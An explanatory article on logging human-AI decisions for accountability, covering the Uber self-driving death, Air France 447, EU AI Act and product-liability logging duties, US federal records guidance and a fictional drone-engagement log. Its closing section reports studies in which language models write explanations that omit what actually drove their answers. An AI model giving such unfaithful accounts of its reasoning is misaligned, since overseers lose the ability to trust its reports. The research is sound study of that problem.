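# Decision logging in human-AI teams: recording who decided what, so that errors can be accounted for

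## What a decision log is and which questions it must answer

Decision logging is the practice of recording how a person and an AI system reached a decision together, so that others can reconstruct it later. It is needed wherever software advises and a person decides, as when a radiologist reads a scan on which a program has marked a suspicious spot, or a targeting officer chooses from a list that a program has ranked. Such software is called a decision-support system, and the person who makes the final decision is the operator. Together they make up a human-AI team.

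*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the US military by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how such a decision might run. Analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move, and asks again for only the options that use forces already in position. The system returns a new option that uses a munition with a larger blast radius, along with a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh that estimate against the chance that the target escapes.

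Suppose the strike then kills people whom neither estimate included. Without a record, investigators have only the order with the commander's name on it and the memories of those involved. They cannot establish whether the commander saw both estimates or only the later one, how old the satellite image was, or how much time the lawyer had. Examining the system may not help either, because engineers may have updated it since and the intelligence fed into it will have changed. The participants will remember a good deal, but knowing the outcome can distort their memories.

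### The decision log and the records that resemble it

A decision log records one human-AI decision: what the system advised, what the person saw and did, and when. Software can capture an interaction trace, meaning the clicks, the screens opened, the warnings dismissed and the time of each. The operator can enter a reason for the decision. The log can also keep the model's written reasoning, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve in a form that people can read. None of these is safe to rely on alone. An operator may open a screen without reading it, or type a reason that makes them look good. A model's written reasoning need not match the process that produced its answer, which is presumably why the same memo suggests that the Pentagon buy only systems whose reasoning traces are faithful as well as readable.

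Organisations often mistake two other records for a decision log. The first is the error log that most software keeps, which lists crashes, timeouts and failed connections. A recommendation can be disastrously wrong even when every component worked as its makers intended, and the error log will then be empty. The second is the official report that most organisations write after a serious error. Its authors know the outcome, choose what to include and work from whatever evidence survives. A decision log is part of that evidence, and a report cannot replace it if it is missing.

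Surveillance video is a tempting but limited substitute for a decision log, as the death of Elaine Herzberg shows. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed her as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the car failed. According to the US transport safety board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a camera inside the car showed the driver looking down towards the centre console for an extended period and looking up about one second before the impact. The board concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the driver's lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone, while a television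 show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The footage showed where she was looking but could not resolve this dispute, which matters a great deal in deciding who was to blame.

### Nobody responsible, or the wrong person

Two different failures make decision logs worth keeping. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule of justice that people hold someone responsible for an action only if she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had suitable alternatives. Traditional machines fit this rule well enough. The manual specifies what the device will do, so the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible if the device departs from the manual. Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive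 waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to his firm. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. A responsibility gap exists when nobody has enough control over a machine's behaviour to be held responsible for it.

A log does not close that gap. If nobody had control, even a perfect record can only show that. But Matthias was writing mainly about machines that act without human intervention, whereas in a human-AI team a person makes the final decision. The more common problem in such teams is that the operator or her superiors may well have known enough and had a real choice, but no one can show it. Logging can provide the missing evidence. Matthias also gives a reason to log decisions as they are made. Investigators cannot directly read what a neural network has learned and can only test it with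 inputs and observe the outputs. If the system keeps learning in use, it will have changed before they can test it.

The opposite failure is to quickly blame the nearest person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this failure after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The automatic system received the water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room had no direct indicator of it. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles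 Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

Elish notes that this does not always happen. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. She points out that the technicians could not have noticed the malfunction, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already located the fault. If she is right, it matters how soon the evidence is available, because people can settle on a story about a careless operator within a day or two. However, her argument is based on a handful of cases and concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal liability.

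The Uber case is a harder test because the evidence was plentiful. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed the company's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of adequate means of dealing with their complacency as contributing causes. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, NHPR reported. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She may not have been merely a crumple zone, since watching the road was her job. But the outcome suggests that a good record does not ensure that blame is distributed in proportion to control. Uber never stood trial, although investigators documented its part in the death and the driver's lawyer raised it at her sentencing.

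The complacency in that finding is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough checking. For example, a writer may send a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it. In a decision log, automation bias makes agreement ambiguous, since an operator who checked a recommendation and one who accepted it unchecked may leave the same entry. Automation bias also matters when deciding who is at fault. Kate Devitt, in a chapter on moral responsibility in military human-AI teams, notes that researchers have studied how attention wanders in people who monitor machines since the Second World War, and that Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two to one the year before the crash. When an organisation relies on vigilance that people are known to lack, the log should record that decision too.

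A log can even help turn operators into a crumple zone, where they absorb the blame for failures they had little control over. If it records every human click but not whether the human could have checked the AI's advice, it is mostly evidence against the human. Devitt examined the marketing for Palantir's military AI platform, which promises "a secure digital record of operations" as operators and AI take action. She found no clear guidance in the public material on how operators could verify the language model's output, and concluded that the effect was to put responsibility back on the people using it.

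### The questions an inquiry asks

The conditions philosophers set for blame work fairly well as a list of what to record. Devitt requires that the person understood the situation, could intervene and had real freedom over the decision, and that their faulty action caused the harm or contributed significantly to it. Adding Matthias's conditions and time, which determines whether the other conditions meant much in practice, gives six questions.

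| Question | Record that answers it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the team know? | The input data with their provenance: source, age and last check | What people knew from elsewhere |
| What did the operator have on display? | The recommendation exactly as it appeared, with any warnings | Whether she read it |
| Who had authority? | Named roles, approvals and handovers | Informal pressure |
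| What alternatives existed? | Options on offer, options the system left out, and the power to refuse or wait | Options nobody thought of |
| Was there time? | Times of display, alert, action and deadline | Competing demands on attention |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Saved inputs and system version, for a replay | What another person would have done |

The top two rows are separate questions because a system can hold information that it doesn't show its operators. At Three Mile Island, the water level was in the system but not on the panel. Authority can be just as unclear. In the targeting example, an analyst, a commander and a lawyer all contributed to the result. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the military designate one accountable individual for each engagement. This would prevent those involved from blaming each other, but it would also settle in advance who the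 crumple zone is, unless the log shows what that individual could see and change.

A decision log must record both when the system detected a hazard and when it alerted the human, because the two times can be far apart. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but, by Devitt's account, alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before it. That was too late for a driver relying on the alert to react, though one watching the road would have had far longer.

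The last question is the easiest to get wrong. If the driver had been watching, she could have taken control and avoided the collision. But Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own safety features while its software was driving, and Elish cites the expectation that the car would have stopped before hitting anyone if they had been on. Both statements can be true, so the answer depends on which factor investigators choose to vary, and they can't settle that choice by consulting a record. They can use a replay, running the saved inputs through the same or an altered system, to find out what the machine would have recommended, but not what the person would have done.

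### Learning from an error and assigning responsibility for it

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Ice had probably blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French civil aviation safety investigation authority, opens by stating that its sole objective is to improve safety and that it does not apportion blame or liability. French law leaves that to a separate judicial investigation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the BEA's director told a meeting that many people had expected the safety investigation to identify responsibilities and even culpabilities.

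Preventing future accidents and assigning blame are separate purposes, and the same finding can affect them in opposite ways. The BEA's specialists in human behaviour asked whether a different crew in the same cockpit would have responded in the same way. If so, the finding is crucial for safety, because the next crew will make the same mistake, but it also comes close to excusing the crew involved. If not, the individuals have more to answer for and the rest of the industry has less to learn.

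The two purposes also affect what people are willing to record. Learning depends on operators admitting that they misread a screen or skipped a check, but an operator who expects a prosecutor to read her stated reason will write it with the prosecutor in mind. The BEA evidently had a similar concern when it called for cameras in cockpits, since in the same recommendation it asked for very strict rules to keep the recordings confidential.

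### The flight recorder as a model

The flight recorder is the usual model for a decision log. Its strengths are that it runs automatically, needs no cooperation from the crew and sits in a casing that can survive a crash. Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, and investigators could still read its recorders after search teams found them on the ocean floor in 2011. Flight recorders store flight data, including the pilots' control inputs, and the sound in the cockpit.

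The recorders did not hold much of what was displayed to the pilots. The BEA found it especially difficult to reconstruct the indications of the flight director, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's display that in effect recommend how to steer. The rules required a recording of the parameters displayed on the left side of the cockpit, but the pilot at the controls was sitting on the right. Investigators had to recalculate the speeds on his display. They ended up with two versions of how long his sensor had stayed frozen and could not determine which was correct. For ten seconds in which the flight director was in a mode that called for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, they could work out only a limit for the position of the bars. They also could not tell whether anyone had cleared messages from the seven-line warning display. Yet the BEA lists the flight director among the possible reasons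 why the crew did not act on the stall warning, because its indications may have led them to think that they were doing the right thing.

Aviation has had trouble recording what pilots saw. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has long called for cockpit cameras. The Air Current, a trade publication, describes the board's 25 years of letters with the Federal Aviation Administration on the subject as a polite record of persistent disagreement. Decision-support software has an advantage here because what it displays is already data, so a program can save the screen as the operator saw it without filming anyone.

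The comparison fails when the question is what the operator understood. According to the BEA, people act on their mental representation of the situation, not on the real situation. The stall warning on flight 447 was loud and the voice recorder picked it up, but the BEA could offer only possible explanations for why the crew did not respond: they may not have recognised the sound, may have dismissed it as spurious, or may have believed that they were flying too fast. Disputes over human-AI decisions often raise the same problem. A log entry can show that an officer accepted a recommendation at 14:02, but not whether the officer did so out of conviction, haste or resignation. Devitt has drawn up interview questions to ask operators about this, including at which points in a decision they felt free to apply their own considerations and precisely when they no longer did. Devitt intends the questions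 chiefly for finding trouble before a system goes into use. An operator answering them after a fatal error would have a good deal to lose.

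## What the law requires to be recorded, kept and handed over

The legal minimum for decision logs is lower than one might expect. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but its logging duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, product liability law gives companies in Europe a stronger practical reason to keep logs. American federal agencies have new guidance on when a chatbot exchange counts as a record. Armed forces work mostly under principles that don't specify what to save.

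### Automatic logs under the AI Act

The AI Act places its logging duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. The duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit or policing. Others are high-risk because they form part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

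Article 12 of the *EU AI Act* (AGORA, 2024) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, to monitor it after sale, and to let the deployer monitor its operation. These requirements all concern how the system behaves, so a program that reads scans could plausibly comply by recording each image, its version number and the score it gave, without recording whether the radiologist saw the warning or overrode it.

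The Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record (appliedAI Institute, *Record-keeping*), so providers have to work it out from the system's purpose and their own risk assessment. Two technical standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, are meant to supply more detail. Some companies are already supplying it themselves. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for failings in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. It marks a log as deficient if it lacks a system ID, a timestamp, the input, the output, an operator ID or risk flags. The list is sensible, but it goes beyond what Article 12 spells out for most systems.

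Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. These logs must contain at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

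Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If they confirm a false match and the wrong man is questioned, the log will show which image produced the match and who confirmed it. It need not show what the two people had on their screens, how long they looked or whether either hesitated. If the system misses someone it should have recognised, the minimum log may contain no image, because it covers only inputs that led to a match. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, and it is then unclear whose names the log must contain.

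The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires police who search recorded footage for a suspect to document each search in the police file. In most cases they must also obtain authorisation from a judge or similar authority, which they have to request within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. Deleting the data protects the person they were looking for, but it also destroys some of the evidence about a search that should not have happened.

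### Six months, and whose logs they are

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs for a time appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law, the main example, may require earlier deletion. Each organisation has to keep only the logs under its own control. If a radiology program runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital may control none of the logs, and its contract will determine whether it can get them after an error. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

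Six months is too short for many errors to surface. A patient may learn two years after a scan that the software and the radiologist both missed her tumour. The provider will still have the technical documentation, which Article 18 requires it to keep for ten years after the system goes on the market, but it may have deleted the log of her scan. A regulator could argue that six months is never appropriate for software that looks for slow-growing disease, and the wording supports that argument but doesn't give another figure. A designer would do better to base the retention period on how long errors take to surface in the field where the system is used.

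Under Article 21 of the Act, a competent authority can obtain the logs from the provider with a reasoned request, and deployers have a general duty to cooperate with authorities. Neither provision gives the injured person access. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This order is reasonable because the provider may need to protect other users quickly. But it means that the company whose product may have failed learns of the incident before anyone independent does, and that company may hold the only logs.

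### The new dates, and the uncertain position of medical devices

The logging duties were to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

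| System | When the AI Act's logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone system for a use in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk system in a product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in machinery | Not directly; the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Older model with no significant design change | Never, unless intended for public authorities, in which case 2 August 2030 |
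| System used exclusively for military purposes | Never |

The exemption for older models covers every unit of a type and model if the provider lawfully put at least one on the market before the relevant date. A private clinic that buys a scan reader in 2030 could therefore receive one without the logging that the Act requires of newer models, provided that the company sold the first unit before August 2028 and has not significantly changed the design. Software changes often, which should limit the exemption, but how far depends on how regulators interpret "significant". The 2030 deadline for public authorities appears in a paragraph of the regulation about systems already on the market, so an agency that buys a new model should not count on the delay. A summary by the law firm Cooley, however, gives 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities in general.

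The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices for now, since the Omnibus ended direct application only for machinery. However, the European Union also gave the Commission power to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the law on a product already offers equivalent protection, and the Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. These articles include Article 12, which requires systems to be able to log, and Article 19, which requires providers to keep logs. The power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to keep any logs its device generated, even if the Act no longer required the device to generate them.

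A separate reform could go further. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where very few of the Act's provisions apply. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament committee largely kept the Commission's proposal for reforming device law. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in more testing, but the warning still matters to hospitals because the AI Act may not guarantee them a usable log.

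### Product liability as a reason to keep more

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death, injury and certain other losses that a defective product caused, without proving that anyone was negligent. They must still prove the defect, which is hard, for example, for a patient who has never seen the program that analysed her scan.

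Article 9 of the directive therefore lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer may try to rebut this.

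Under Article 10, it is risky for a company to delete logs early to avoid having to disclose them. First, courts must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the means of logging the law requires. This will matter more for AI systems once the AI Act's duties apply. Second, courts must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer that has deleted its logs may then have little evidence to rebut the presumption.

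Six months is also short compared with the time limits for claims. A claimant generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The manufacturer generally remains liable for ten years after putting the product on the market, and for up to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

This incentive alone will not produce balanced logs. The directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, while national negligence law governs claims that the radiologist was careless. A manufacturer therefore gains most from a log that shows the software giving good advice and the radiologist ignoring it. It has less reason to record that the warning was hard to see or that the program had raised 40 false alarms that morning. If the manufacturer decides what is logged, the radiologist could become the moral crumple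 zone that Elish described. A hospital should specify in its contract what the log must record about the system as well as about its staff.

### When a chatbot exchange becomes a federal record

In the United States, a federal agency may destroy its records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, but material that is not a record has no such protection. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum of 21 August 2026, whether AI material is a record depends on whether the agency relied on it in a decision, used it for official business, circulated it or brought it into its own systems. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record.

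Prompts and outputs are likely to be records if the agency has saved them in its own system and used them for official purposes. They are probably not records if nobody acted on them, or if an employee kept them only to refresh her memory. The same test applies to audit trails, the automatic histories of queries and results. An agency can store a history of everything its staff do with a chatbot without creating a record. If its security department then captures one employee's history to investigate misuse, that history becomes a record.

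An analyst might ask a commercial chatbot which of several ports is most likely to close because of a strike. She puts the answer into a report in her own words, and the agency reroutes supplies because of it. The memorandum includes the opposite case, in which an employee uses a chatbot for early research on a white paper, then changes her focus and never uses the answers. Her exchange with the chatbot is probably not a record.

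The analyst used the answer and the agency relied on it, which suggests that the exchange is a record. But the agency has not necessarily "received", in the legal sense, material that is only on a vendor's platform. The exchange is almost certainly a record if she saved it in the project file. If she left it in the chat window, its status is arguable, and the memorandum leaves the decision to the agency.

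Even if the exchange is a record, the agency may not have to keep it for long. The memorandum classes a record used to create a later one as intermediary, and the agency may destroy it as soon as the later record exists. A transitory record is one needed for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations, and the agency may destroy it once it is no longer needed. The report falls under the schedule for reports, for which "the fact that AI was used is secondary". If the chatbot was wrong, an inquiry a year later could have the report but nothing to show what the chatbot advised. A general audit trail would become a record if investigators captured it, but the memorandum does not require the agency to keep it until then. The agency also need not preserve the chatbot, because commercial software is not a record, so it may be impossible to replay the exchange.

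An agency can close this gap with its own rules. The memorandum mentions staff who use AI to search for documents requested under freedom of information law. Their agency may require them to save the prompts in each case file so that it can defend the search if challenged. The same rule would work for any report that a decision depends on. The memorandum covers only records management, not the discovery of electronic evidence in lawsuits, so a court may require an agency to preserve more.

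A different statute, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, makes a president's official records public property. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to President Trump in late October 2026, arguing that the Act covers his and his staff's chatbot prompts and the answers. They cited press reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in December 2025, and had asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president. They requested a briefing by 11 November on how the White House retains such material.

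The letter states a legal position but does not settle it. Raskin and Garcia are the senior Democrats on their committees, where their party is in the minority, so they had little power to compel the information they asked for. Their argument seems strongest for questions that bore on an official decision and weaker for idle conversation, but telling the two apart would require a record of the whole exchange.

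### What binds armed forces

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* bases the military exclusion on the EU treaty's provision on national security and on the special nature of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. Because the use must be exclusive, a police force that uses the same image-recognition program as an army cannot rely on the army's exemption. The boundary is less clear for security services, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

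In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems should be "traceable". Relevant personnel should understand the technology and how it was developed, and others should be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. This would help an inquiry find out how engineers built a targeting system, but the principle does not require anyone to save the list of targets that an officer saw on a particular night, or set how long to keep it.

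Directive 3000.09 is more detailed, but it is about weapons. The January 2023 revision requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and sets out tests and reviews for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that it does not cover decision-support systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out potential targets to its operator, but a separate program that sends a ranked list of targets to a planning cell can affect just as many lives without being part of a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to such systems and requiring logs that others can audit.

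Congress has so far focused on systems rather than individual decisions. The defence authorization act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under section 1533 of the act for 2026, a Pentagon team is to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note. Neither provision specifies what a targeting cell must record when it accepts a recommendation. The National Archives memorandum applies to the Pentagon as a federal agency, but its rule on intermediary records could allow a unit to destroy a recommendation once the strike order exists, unless a more specific schedule requires keeping it.

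Britain's main text is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that defence staff must follow, though it is internal policy, not statute. It makes senior officers responsible for the ethical risks of AI and requires project teams to assess and document those risks over a system's life. Like the American texts, it mainly covers whether a system is fit to use. Teams must decide for themselves which details of each recommendation or override to save, and when they may delete them.

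## What to record for each decision

The AI Act and the military policies don't specify most of what a decision log should contain. Technical standards are supposed to fill the gap, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes this arrangement as circular, because the Act leaves the details to a standard and the official request for that standard refers back to the Act. A designer can instead start from the test in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), under which a record is adequate only if readers can use it to reconstruct both the decision and its context.

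### A sample record

In a fictional example, an air-defence crew protects a base against drones. On 16 September 2026, its decision-support system classifies a radar track as a hostile drone, and nine seconds later the operator approves an attack on it. The object is actually a civilian survey drone. A good record of this decision might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input data | Radar track 4417, updated at 14:02:09. Copy of the civil drone register, last checked 14 months ago, in July 2025. No camera image. |
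| Version and settings | Classifier 5.2, unchanged since March. Alert threshold 0.85; an update on 14 September lowered it from 0.90. The system manager approved the update. No notice to crews on file. |
| Recommendation as displayed | 14:02:10: "Hostile drone, confidence 0.87. Engage." Other options on screen: keep tracking, request visual check. Screen image attached. |
| Results not displayed | Civilian drone 0.09, unknown object 0.04. |
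| Warning | 14:02:12: "Identity data 14 months old." Operator dismissed it at 14:02:14. |
| Operator's action | 14:02:19: approved without changes. Did not open the identity page, request a visual check or escalate. |
| Stated reason | 14:03:05: "Hostile profile, closing on base." |
| Identity and authority | Operator B, duty engagement officer. Standing order allows engagement of drones without further approval. |
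| Time available | System's estimate at 14:02:10: object reaches the base at 14:02:40. |
| Clocks | All devices synchronised to one source, error below 0.1 seconds. |
| Outcome | Added 17 September: civilian survey drone. |

The outcome should stay visibly separate from the rest, as it does here, because nobody in the crew knew it at 14:02.

### The data and the machine

Saved input data help investigators to tell a bad model from bad data. In the sample record, the drone register is an obvious possible source of error, because the copy was 14 months old and the owner could have registered the drone since then. If the log contained only "no match in register", an investigator could conclude that the drone was unregistered, when the entry shows only that it was missing from an old copy. The log should therefore record where each input came from and how old it is.

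Saving inputs takes storage and creates a second copy of sensitive material, such as intercepted messages or medical scans. A link takes less space and creates no copy, but the linked source can change. If the registry adds the drone the next day, anyone who follows the link will find it listed and wonder how the crew missed it. A demonstration record about an equipment fault in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) avoids this problem by pointing to a numbered snapshot of the evidence.

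The version and settings take very little effort to save, and in this case they help explain the error. The score of 0.87 lies between the old threshold and the new one, so a week earlier the same track would have produced no alert. Without a record of the threshold, investigators would see a wrong classification and a quick approval, but not that somebody had decided to show crews weaker cases. The compliance tool that Driouich and colleagues built marks a log as deficient if it lacks a link to the system version that would let others reproduce the result. In this case the version number alone would not be enough, because the threshold had changed but the classifier had not.

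*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which designers recalibrate or retrain the system. Lowering a threshold is a systemic decision, and a log that starts when an alert appears will miss it. It is better to give every change of settings its own entry that records who approved it and whether the operators were told. Vendors may object that their settings are trade secrets, but that concern is better met by restricting who can read the entry than by omitting it.

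### What was on the screen

The recommendation as displayed is the best evidence of what the operator had in front of her, and it can differ a good deal from what the database holds. The score of 0.87 might appear as a number, the word "high" or a red triangle, and the option to request a visual check might be a large button or the fourth item in a menu. After the Air France crash, investigators had to recalculate what one pilot's display had shown, and they could not recover some of it.

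The simplest solution is to save both an image of the screen, for people to look at, and the underlying values, for software to search. At one megabyte per image and 500 decisions a day, the images take up only half a gigabyte a day. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, since a radiologist's screen may include the names of other patients.

It is easy to leave out what the confidence score means and which alternatives the system considered. Ideally, about 87 of every 100 tracks that score 0.87 for hostile turn out to be hostile, but many systems' scores are not this reliable, so the entry should link to test results for that version and setting. The entry should also list the alternatives, including those that the system calculated but did not display. The operator saw a hostile drone at 0.87 but not the 0.09 for a civilian one. The lower score might not have changed her mind, but investigators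 cannot assess whether the designers should have displayed it unless it was recorded.

For each warning, the log should record the exact text, when it appeared and how it disappeared. An operator may close a warning, but it may also time out or end up behind another window. A recorded dismissal proves that someone pressed a button, but its meaning depends on what the button did. If the warning covered the map, the operator had to dismiss it to see the track at all, so the dismissal is weak evidence of her attitude to old data. The log should also let reviewers count the warnings she received that hour. This takes little storage, but it lets her managers measure her working habits as well as how the software behaves.

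### What the operator did, and when

"Approved" and "rejected" are too coarse to describe what the operator did. Gaube and colleagues list correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision among the ways people intervene, and an operator can also ask for verification before deciding. If the log lacks categories for these actions, a radiologist who rewrote half of a draft report and one who signed it unread will both appear to have accepted it.

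The demonstration record in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* logs each step of a decision separately. A reviewer rejects one argument because it does not apply to the serial number in question, adds evidence that replacing a sensor had not fixed the fault, and then authorises a diagnosis of a faulty linkage. Over these steps, the system's score for a sensor fault falls from 0.91 to −1.02, while its score for the linkage stays at 0.84. Readers can therefore see that the reviewer changed the result. If the log held only the final step, the reviewer would appear to have agreed with the system.

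Recording such detail can take the operator time. An operator should not have to fill in a form when a drone is thirty seconds away, so in fast work the software should derive the action from the interaction trace and leave any questions until later.

The log should record both who made the decision and what authority they had to make it. A login does not reliably identify a person if several people share it, as they often do in busy control rooms and hospital wards, and even a correct name does not show that the person had the right to decide. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, requires logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome. A decision log should also record whether the approver could have waited or refused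 without asking anyone. Since this is personal data about staff, an organisation can put a code in the log and keep the list of names elsewhere. If it keeps neither the codes nor the names, blame will tend to fall on whoever was on the rota.

Times logged by different devices can be compared reliably only if their clocks agree. If the clock on the approval console had been eight seconds slow, the log would have put the approval at 14:02:11, a second before the warning appeared, and the operator would seem never to have had a chance to read it. If the clock had been six seconds slow, she would seem to have approved the attack while the warning was still on her screen. Synchronising clocks is easy on a network but harder for equipment that works offline in the field, where the log should at least include an estimate of the clock error. Designers should also record when the display showed a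 message, because a server may have sent it some seconds earlier.

What an approval after nine seconds proves about the care she took is a harder matter, but without reliable times nobody can raise it.

### Inaction and silence

If Operator B had let the alert expire and the drone had been hostile, an inquiry would have needed a record of the expiry too. Many logs would not contain one, because the software writes an entry only when somebody presses a button. The software should instead write an entry whenever a recommendation closes, including when time runs out. Software engineers have begun to treat refusals as events to be recorded. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites a November 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, for receipts that cover declined actions as well as approvals and executed actions.

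Cases in which the system never raised an alert are harder to record. With the old threshold, the system would have scored the track at 0.87 and displayed nothing. Similarly, a program reading a scan may leave a tumour unmarked because nothing scored above its threshold, and the radiologist may take the lack of a mark as reassurance. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft from the European standards committee CEN, covers such cases because its definition of an event includes an expected change "which does not occur".

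A blank screen can mean that the program was switched off, crashed, received a type of scan it cannot read, or read the scan and scored it low. The log should record which of these happened and whether the screen showed the radiologist which it was, because a tool that leaves the radiologist unable to tell "nothing found" from "not analysed" is defective, however accurate its model is.

Silent cases are hard to log in full because there are so many of them. A screening program may pass thousands of normal scans for every cancer it misses. One compromise is to save the score, model version and threshold for every case, and the full record only for cases close to the threshold and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a model can score a tumour far below the threshold.

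### Stated reasons are testimony

Operator B approved the attack at 14:02:19 and entered her reason at 14:03:05. The entry shows what she was willing to write 46 seconds after the decision, which may not be why she approved the attack, even if she wrote it honestly. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the experimenters suggested it.

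Language models do something similar. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found the same weakness in newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint in the prompt changed the answer of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

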